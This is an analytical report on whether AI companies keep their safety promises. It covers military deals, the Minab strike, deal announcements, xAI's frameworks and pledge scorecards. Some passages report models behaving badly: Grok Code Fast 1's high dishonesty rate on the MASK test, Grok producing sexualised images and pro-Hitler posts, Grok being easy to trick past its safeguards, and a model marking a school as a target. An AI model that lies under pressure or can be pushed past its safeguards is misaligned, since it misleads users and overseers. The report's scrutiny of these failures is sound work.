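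Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic had. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its deal with the Pentagon and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In early March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. She supported a role for AI in national security but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. Her resignation is evidence that the decision was hurried, but she did not allege that anyone had crossed a red line.

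OpenAI's limits are partly binding, since it can end the contract if the Pentagon violates them. Outsiders can't yet test the limits because they can't see the filters or the requests. The announcement is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the refusal is of Anthropic's, because OpenAI gained a customer by signing, and even a company that didn't care about the limits would have had good reason to announce them that week.

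### The strike on Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a preliminary finding by US military investigators that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data.

The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that includes Claude and was built under a $1.3 billion contract. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven to identify points of interest. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude was involved in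 choosing the school.

In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). But RT's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* quotes him as saying in the same interview that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines". His reason was that a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed that principle.

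The Next Web objects that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. He cannot be certain, as the objection says, but he has a partial answer. Anthropic's limit covers only weapons that operate without any human involvement, and a person almost certainly approved a Tomahawk strike planned by military staff. If so, no red line was crossed, whatever Claude contributed. This defence works only because the limit is so narrow that one officer's approval would have kept the use within the rules even if Claude had suggested the school, ranked it highly and recommended the missile.

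The value of such an approval depends on how long the officer had to review the target. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had divided the reviews among themselves that day, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Fifty teams would have had 72 minutes. The team numbers are illustrative, and planners may have approved many of the targets weeks earlier. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created the original Project Maven, raised a similar worry at a Stanford workshop when he asked whether "a thousand targets" would be "the right targets".

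The investigation seems to have reached a related conclusion. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg described the unreleased review in September. According to a summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the review cited old satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The summary does not make clear which AI tools they meant. If the account is accurate, the people who approved the strike relied too heavily on software, a danger that a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not address.

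*Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes simulated trials by the testing company Vals AI, in which Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target between 69% and 72% of the time. Anthropic released this model months after the Minab strike, so the result cannot explain what happened there. But it supports Amodei's view that these models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that unreliability also makes a hurried human check look inadequate.

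### Limits that a supplier cannot observe

A supplier would need records of the requests sent to its model, what other software did with the answers, and who approved the attack and how long they took to know whether a military customer has respected a ban on autonomous weapons. On a classified network, the customer holds all of these records. Even a complete log of requests would not be enough, because it would not show what each request was for. An analyst who asks Claude to list the buildings in a satellite image might be planning an attack or trying to avoid a school. Surveillance is similarly hard to check, because a search through purchased location data looks much the same whether the people in it are foreign suspects or ordinary Americans.

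The absence of reported violations is therefore weak evidence. If a customer has a 10% chance of breaking a limit in a given year, and the supplier would discover and report 90% of breaches, a year without a report lowers the chance that a breach occurred to about 1%. If the supplier would discover and report only 5% of breaches, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. Anthropic's admission about Minab suggests that its own detection rate is closer to 5%. OpenAI says that its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If that is true, its detection rate is much higher, but the public cannot check this.

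To monitor its customer more closely, a supplier would need some control over the model after delivery, and the US government increasingly treats that control as a threat. Judge Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. OpenAI's agreement gives it "full discretion" over its safety filters, but if the memo applies to those filters, OpenAI may now need the Pentagon's permission to tighten them.

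## Deals announced with little or no safety language, 2025 and 2026

In several of the largest AI deals of 2025 and 2026, the companies announced no tests, safety policies or safety budgets. They also announced no limits like the two that Anthropic had stated in public and fought over with the Pentagon. The omission could be evidence of carelessness if careless companies are more likely to leave safety out. But a company may also leave it out because it now covers safety in other documents, or because its intended readers want to know about something else.

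### Counting the safety claims

Anthropic's posts about two Amazon investments make the clearest comparison. In September 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, Anthropic mentioned its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its safety policy and its tests of new models. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and said it could invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. In its post about the 2026 deal, Anthropic wrote about chips, revenue and reliability and made no safety claim.

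The announcements of other large deals also contained little or no safety language. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. In November, Anthropic (2025) announced investments of up to $10 billion from the chip designer NVIDIA and up to $5 billion from Microsoft, and agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) announced a $50 billion investment by Amazon. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of Google's AI chips.

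The counts below cover full sentences in the body of each announcement, including executives' quotations. They exclude headlines, opening summary bullet points, later updates and links. A sentence counts as a safety claim if it describes how someone handles, or will handle, risks from AI systems. The loose count also includes sentences that only call a product or research safe or secure, mention governance, or express hope that AI will benefit humanity.

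| Announcement | Sentences | Safety claims | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests in Anthropic, September 2023 | 25 | 7 | 11 |
| Stargate, January 2025 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA invest in Anthropic, November 2025 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon invests in OpenAI, February 2026 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Google and Broadcom supply Anthropic, April 2026 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon invests again in Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

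Another reader might classify a few sentences differently, but the gap would remain because those sentences are weak examples of safety language. OpenAI and SoftBank, the Japanese investor that co-leads Stargate, looked forward to building AGI "for the benefit of all of humanity", which is an aim rather than a way of handling risk. In the Amazon announcement, OpenAI advertised a business product with "built-in governance".

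Outsiders lost less information than the drop from seven safety sentences to zero suggests. Only two of the seven sentences from 2023 named a procedure. One cited the trust and the policy, and the other promised the tests. The other five expressed a commitment, listed organisations and pledges that both companies supported, or described Amazon's service too vaguely for anyone to check.

These are a handful of very large deals, so they can't show how common the omission is. One exception was the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails", but its April 2026 revision did not. Anthropic's announcement of its $30 billion funding round in February 2026 mentioned safety only once, in a quote from the investment chief of GIC, a Singaporean fund that invested in the round, who praised the company for "setting a new standard for safety, performance,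 and scale".

### Why the claims disappeared

By 2026, companies were writing about safety in frameworks and system cards, and a California law required large developers to publish much of this material. The law also gave companies a reason to keep safety out of press releases, because they could be fined for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If companies moved safety claims out of their announcements for these reasons, the omissions should have begun around the time the legal duties did, and at least some announcements should have directed readers to the other documents.

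Stargate and the Microsoft and NVIDIA deal were both announced before the California law took effect, Stargate by almost a year. None of the five later announcements in the table cites a framework or a system card, although Anthropic had cited its policy in a single sentence in 2023. The documents required by law do not always replace the older promises. Gallagher describes the framework that Anthropic wrote for the California law as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Still, by 2026 Anthropic was publishing far more about its tests than it had in 2023, though not in the announcement.

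The intended audience had also changed. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, with Sam Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle beside him (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). The announcement promised American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of American jobs. In April 2026, Anthropic was writing partly for customers whose service had suffered at peak hours. It told them that its annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in a few months, and that nearly a gigawatt of new capacity would arrive by the end of the year.

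In May 2026 Anthropic rented a whole data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 AI chips, from Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In the announcement, Anthropic repeated a pledge to cover any rise in household electricity prices caused by its American data centres, and said it preferred to build in democratic countries with secure supply chains. The company was still willing to make promises in a deal announcement, some of them fairly specific, but they addressed concerns about electricity bills and China rather than the safety of its models.

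If audience is the main reason some announcements include safety claims and others don't, the same company should make them to one audience and omit them for another. OpenAI did this in February 2026. It announced Amazon's $50 billion investment without a safety claim, and the next day it published three red lines and part of the contract for its Pentagon deal. A change in OpenAI's priorities is very unlikely to explain a difference between consecutive days.

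Audience doesn't fully explain the difference, because Amazon's customers were also the main readers in 2023, and Anthropic wrote seven safety claims for them. Perhaps Anthropic had more need to introduce itself then. Amazon was also taking its first stake, which raised the question of who would control Anthropic, while the 2026 deal enlarged an existing partnership. But NVIDIA was a new partner in November 2025, and that announcement has no safety claims either. GIC's compliment also suggests that at least one large investor thinks safety is worth mentioning.

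A change of priorities would be the most worrying explanation. If that were the cause, we would expect worse conduct at about the same time, such as shorter tests, weaker policies or fewer safety staff. Anthropic did withdraw its commitment to pause less than two months before its April announcements. But in April, when it twice announced deals without mentioning safety, it also restricted Claude Mythos Preview, giving up sales of its strongest model.

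OpenAI's conduct did not match its safety language either. The company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week after an investment announcement full of safety values, and it slowed development of Astra about six months after an announcement that had none. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the presence or absence of safety language would have been a poor predictor of what these two did.

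The audience for these announcements seems to be the main reason they contain little or no safety language. The shift of that language to other documents also seems to have contributed after January 2026. Changed priorities may have contributed too, but the announcements are poor evidence of this, because a company with unchanged priorities would have written much the same text.

The omission also becomes less informative as it becomes more common. In the earlier example of 100 careful and 100 careless companies, leaving out a warm sentence lowered the probability that a company was careful from 50% to 33%, because nearly all the others had included one. Suppose instead that only five of the careful companies and two of the careless ones include it. Then 95 careful and 98 careless companies leave it out, and the probability falls only to 49%. The lack of safety language in a 2026 computing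 deal is therefore very weak evidence that a company is careless.

### Musk's claimed right to take back the computers

After the SpaceX deal, Musk wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release had no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

If the clause exists, it is binding, but Musk did not define harm to humanity, and SpaceX, which owns a competitor of Anthropic's, would decide when the clause applies. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he later said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX might need the machines "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX could therefore end the lease for commercial reasons fairly soon anyway, so the safety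 clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act faster. Outsiders can't check that without the contract.

### xAI's announcements

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into X. Like Anthropic, xAI left safety out of its deal announcements, but the two companies acted differently.

xAI (2026) announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion. The announcement has 16 sentences and no safety claims, strict or loose, by the same counting method as in the table. The company wrote that it had computing power equal to over one million NVIDIA H100 chips and was training its next model, Grok 5. It also advertised its "lightning-fast image and video generation models".

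When the funding was announced, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, cites a Bloomberg report from the next day that Grok was generating thousands of "undressed" images an hour. California's attorney general opened an investigation a week later, and Britain's online safety regulator opened one the same month. X then stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

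SpaceX bought xAI a few weeks after the scandal. Forrester (2026), in *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*, quotes Musk's description of the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". Musk justified the deal commercially by predicting that space would become the cheapest place to run AI computers within two or three years. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter article, reads "sentient sun" as a fanciful description of highly advanced AI. The stated mission includes no limit on what the company would build and no indication of how anyone would control it.

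Musk presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety when he testified against OpenAI that spring. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he answered, "Why would it be a card?" Axios pointed out that xAI calls its own versions "model cards".

### The honesty threshold

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so it owed the public a safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. The complete version came in August, six months after the deadline, by Gallagher's account. Meanwhile, xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a public safety report, and Fortune (2025) noted that it had done the same with earlier versions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. That is later than Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but earlier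 than OpenAI's for GPT-4o, so xAI was not alone in publishing late.

The framework that xAI (2025) issued on the same day set an unusually clear rule for deployment, which required a system to have a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK test. This rate is the share of questions on which a model consistently gives one answer when asked neutrally but contradicts it when something in the prompt pushes it to lie.

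Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new coding model. In the card, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and noted that this was higher than Grok 4's, but did not mention the threshold.

xAI's explanation was that the model was meant for coding and would not be widely used as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It thought its safety training might be partly to blame, because it taught the model to answer any question that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. But the same card acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model, since it acts on a user's files and does not merely talk. A coding assistant that misreports whether its code passed a test could also do real damage.

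xAI had a better defence available and didn't use it. Its framework allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The example it gives, however, is a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted users who would defend systems with it. xAI sold Grok Code Fast 1 through outside partners and its own service for business customers, and made no argument that the benefits outweighed the risk.

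xAI broke its own safety threshold. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* came to the same conclusion and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch and accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". That accusation is only partly fair, because xAI left out the comparison with its own rule but published the number that let Stein-Perlman make it. The card also reported some better results. The model refused every harmful request on xAI's own test and scored lower than Grok 4 on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking.

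*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If so, releasing a model that exceeded the threshold did little harm by itself. But xAI ignored its own lenient rule within a week, which gives outsiders little reason to trust it to follow stricter ones.

According to Gallagher, xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. Chance alone could easily move a score on a 1,000-question test by three percentage points, so the result cannot be distinguished from a failure, although it complies with the rule as written.

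xAI's documents improved as the California law approached. On 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new framework and wrote that it complied with the law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, for hacking and for harmful manipulation. The funding announcement without a safety claim came only six days after the new framework, so the move of safety language to required documents is a plausible explanation for xAI as well.

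Between January and April 2026, xAI and Anthropic both announced deals worth tens of billions of dollars without making a safety claim of their own. At the time, xAI was dealing with investigations into its image generator, and Anthropic was holding back its strongest model. A reader could distinguish the two companies on safety from their frameworks and model cards, but not from these announcements.

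### Microsoft's handling of Grok 4

Microsoft sells xAI's models through its cloud, so it had a commercial reason to praise them. It added Grok 3 in May 2025, in time for its annual developer conference, where Musk appeared with Satya Nadella. Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) opens by calling both companies "thrilled" and offers customers two weeks of free use.

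Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4. Days before its release in July, Grok had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) summarises reporting by The Verge that Microsoft spent July trying to make the model misbehave, and that one source called some early results "very ugly". Microsoft then gave the model to a few customers instead of launching it generally.

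Microsoft opened Grok 4 to more customers on 29 September 2025, 82 days after xAI released it. It did not declare the model ready for general production use until 27 February 2026, in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026). By comparison, Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out.

Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, the September launch post, says that the model went through "a suite of safety tests" and is "not a deploy and forget model", but does not give the safety findings. Those are in the model's catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), where the company reports that it found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way, more likely to produce harmful content, and easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards. This is the best evidence that safety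 statements had moved from announcements to technical documents, because the announcement links to a document containing findings that the announcement omits.

A seller that did not care about safety would be unlikely to tell customers that one of its products is worse than the others, so the entry is evidence that Microsoft cared about safety. Microsoft also had selfish reasons to publish it. The warning shifts some responsibility to customers, whom Microsoft advises to run their own tests, and Grok's messages about Hitler had made the risk to Microsoft's reputation obvious. Microsoft was not consistently cautious, either. When it launched Grok 4, it was already selling Grok Code Fast 1, which had failed xAI's own honesty threshold.

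Microsoft sells Grok 4.3 with stronger warnings than it gave for Grok 4. Its *grok-4.3* describes the model as "less safe" than the others the company sells directly, with much higher success rates for attempts to get around its safeguards. Microsoft had told Grok 4 customers that they should use its content filter and safety instructions. It requires both for Grok 4.3, and adds that they "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

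## Joint safety pledges scored across many companies

Companies that made different promises are hard to compare, because one with a poor record may only have promised more than the others. Joint pledges reduce this problem, since several companies sign much the same text, sometimes with a government, and outsiders can compare what each does next. These pledges are seldom part of a deal, but companies cite them when announcing one. Amazon cited its White House commitments when it invested in Anthropic in September 2023, and Google Cloud cited the Frontier Model Forum two months later.

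### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit association for developing and deploying the most capable AI models safely. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In October 2023 the Forum made loose procedural promises in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. It said it would publish technical findings and set up an advisory board, but gave no date for the board beyond "the coming months". It also hoped that its members' research on national security would help AI laboratories work out how to disclose dangerous discoveries responsibly.

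The Forum was more specific about money. Its AI Safety Fund would give more than $10 million to independent researchers, paid for by the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. That was a small sum for companies of this size. A month earlier, Amazon alone had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, about 400 times as much. Even a company that cared little about safety could easily have afforded its share of the fund, so contributing was very weak evidence that a company cared.

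The fund made its first grants in April 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money was only for research on deployed versions of models, so none of it could fund outside testing of a model before release. The second round took much longer. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and named 11 recipients in December 2025, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They shared more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each on average. The Forum received more than 100 proposals, so a shortage of applicants probably doesn't explain the delay.

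The Forum gave no total for the first round in that announcement. If the fund held exactly $10 million and the second round used $5 million, the first round and the unspent money total $5 million. The verdict on the fund is "kept" because it has paid named researchers and the Forum set no date for spending it all.

The fund has become less independent, however. The Meridian Institute, which first ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum is an association of AI companies, so it now manages money for independent research on its own members' models. The December grants still went to researchers who look for faults in such models, including Apollo Research, which is building tools to detect scheming by AI agents.

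### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September. Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

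The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who obtained them could use to run a copy. They also agreed to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, and publish reports on their models. Finally, they promised to study risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". The administration then issued an executive order on AI. The government later rescinded the order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

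Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator it met. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole group settled the rest by discussion. The group used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and journalism.

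The average score was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies had signed nearly the same text, so no one could have predicted the differences in their scores from their signatures.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Each of the 16 companies could earn one point for each of three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Amazon and Google earned one point each, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and the other 11 earned none, for a total of 8 out of 48. The detailed scores in one version of the paper also give Palantir all three points, which would raise the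 average to 23%. But the text of that version lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, and the abstract of the published version still gives the average as 17%.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company protected its weights, so a company that protected them without disclosing it gets the same score as one that did nothing. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how, and this commitment did not require it to.

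Suppose 100 companies protect their weights well and 100 do not, and only 30 companies, all in the first group, publish enough to earn a point. A company without a point would still have a 41% chance (70 in 170) of protecting its weights well. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But they point out that at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

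Public reporting is a fairer test, because a company that owes a report and publishes nothing has broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their main model could do, which also helps them sell it. Only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A zero isn't always a breach, because a company owed a report only if it had released a model that the pledge covered. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

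The scores can also make a company look better than its conduct warrants. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for identifying AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The researchers gave credit for a useful step even when the company contradicted it elsewhere. OpenAI came first even though, in the period they covered, it had given its Superalignment team far less computing power than it promised and rushed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o through in a week. Journalists made both facts public, but the researchers excluded their reports from the scoring.

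The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%.

These two comparisons are nearly identical, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection. Inflection signed early but scored 37%, level with the weakest companies in the September group. That is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. More likely, the leading developers scored higher because they get more scrutiny and have more staff to write safety documents. Forum membership was worth about one point out of 30 in the scoring, which accounts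 for only about 3 of the 34 percentage points in the gap.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did. OpenAI might have met the same 25 of the 30 indicators without signing the commitments. The researchers recommended that future signatories report after six months on what they had done for each commitment, partly so that outsiders could see what had changed.

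### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would produce safety frameworks. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, the French company Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The Seoul pledge was much easier to check because it required a public document by 10 February 2025.

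The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published its grades nine days after the deadline. Ten of the 16 companies had publicly fallen short on at least one part of the commitment, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group exists to hold AI companies to their promises, so it may grade harshly, but there is little room for opinion about whether a company published a framework by the deadline.

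The pledge is rated "broken" for the ten companies that fell short on the day of the deadline, though some, such as xAI, caught up later. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds even among companies that met the deadline. The pledge set a firm date for the frameworks but was much less specific about how strict they had to be, so a company could comply with a weak one.

### The AI Safety Index

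The Future of Life Institute publishes grades for leading AI companies twice a year. For its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

| Company | Average | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
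|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The institute concluded that the commercial conduct and legislative positions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with their leaders' public reassurances, making stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors did.

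The "unreliable proxy" finding agrees with much of the evidence from individual deals, but it is a judgement about three companies, not a measured correlation between promises and conduct. It also doesn't mean that published commitments are worthless as evidence. Four developers appear in both the index and the White House scoring, and the two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because both exercises rely heavily on what companies publish.

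The index also shows how two companies that signed the Seoul pledge, Z.ai and Mistral, later compared with two that did not, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Almost sixteen months after the pledge's deadline, Z.ai still had not published a framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The signers scored no better on safety frameworks than the non-signers. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek each got an F.

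The other five companies in the index had all signed the pledge and published frameworks. The institute notes that they published or updated these frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. They may therefore have acted partly because of the law rather than the pledge.

### The limits of expert grades

The institute that grades the companies also takes a side in the debate over AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. When the grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A panel that considers building advanced AI reckless will probably give few high marks, though this does not make the grades wrong.

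Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Two indicators are too few to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI. But the four companies that ignored the survey also gave the reviewers less evidence, and three of them failed. As with the White House scores, the reviewers may have mistaken secrecy for inaction.

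Mistral objected to the approach itself, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit for ordinary business uses, where the customer knows the risks better than Mistral does. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, since someone who wanted to misuse a model would not add the controls.

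The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A company would average 2.7 if seven reviewers each gave it a B-, but also if four gave it an A- and three gave it a D+, which would show that experts disagree sharply about what careful conduct is. Military work is a likely source of disagreement. The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", but other experts might have thought better of a company that helps its country's armed forces within limits.

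The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its average was 2.28 and a C+ required 2.3. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The broad ordering is more reliable than any single grade. Anthropic's average is twice Meta's and about four times xAI's, and it would take a lot of bias in the reviews to reverse that order.

### The White House Accord as a test in progress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Anthropic's Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

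Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls that stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent external auditor should also assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results.

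The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, which is even less definite than the "bridge to government action" of 2023. The commitments are procedural promises, but the companies made them to a president who could embarrass or punish a company that ignored them.

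*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. Companies rarely draft terms they expect to find burdensome, so this is a reason to think that signing required little, at least of Meta. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. They may have objected to the terms, or thought the terms suited companies whose main AI business is training models.

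The September text had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after a meeting with the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The last column of the table shows what an outsider could look for.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it, and whether it is new |
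| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, access and right to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying | Whether the company says that it met |

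These promises are more precise than most of the White House commitments of 2023, which had no dates. The last promise is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the companies as saying only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee did not meet could say that it had tried. The accord also repeats a weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which were the same for companies with very different businesses. Nvidia mainly designs chips, so a safety team there would do different work from one at Anthropic.

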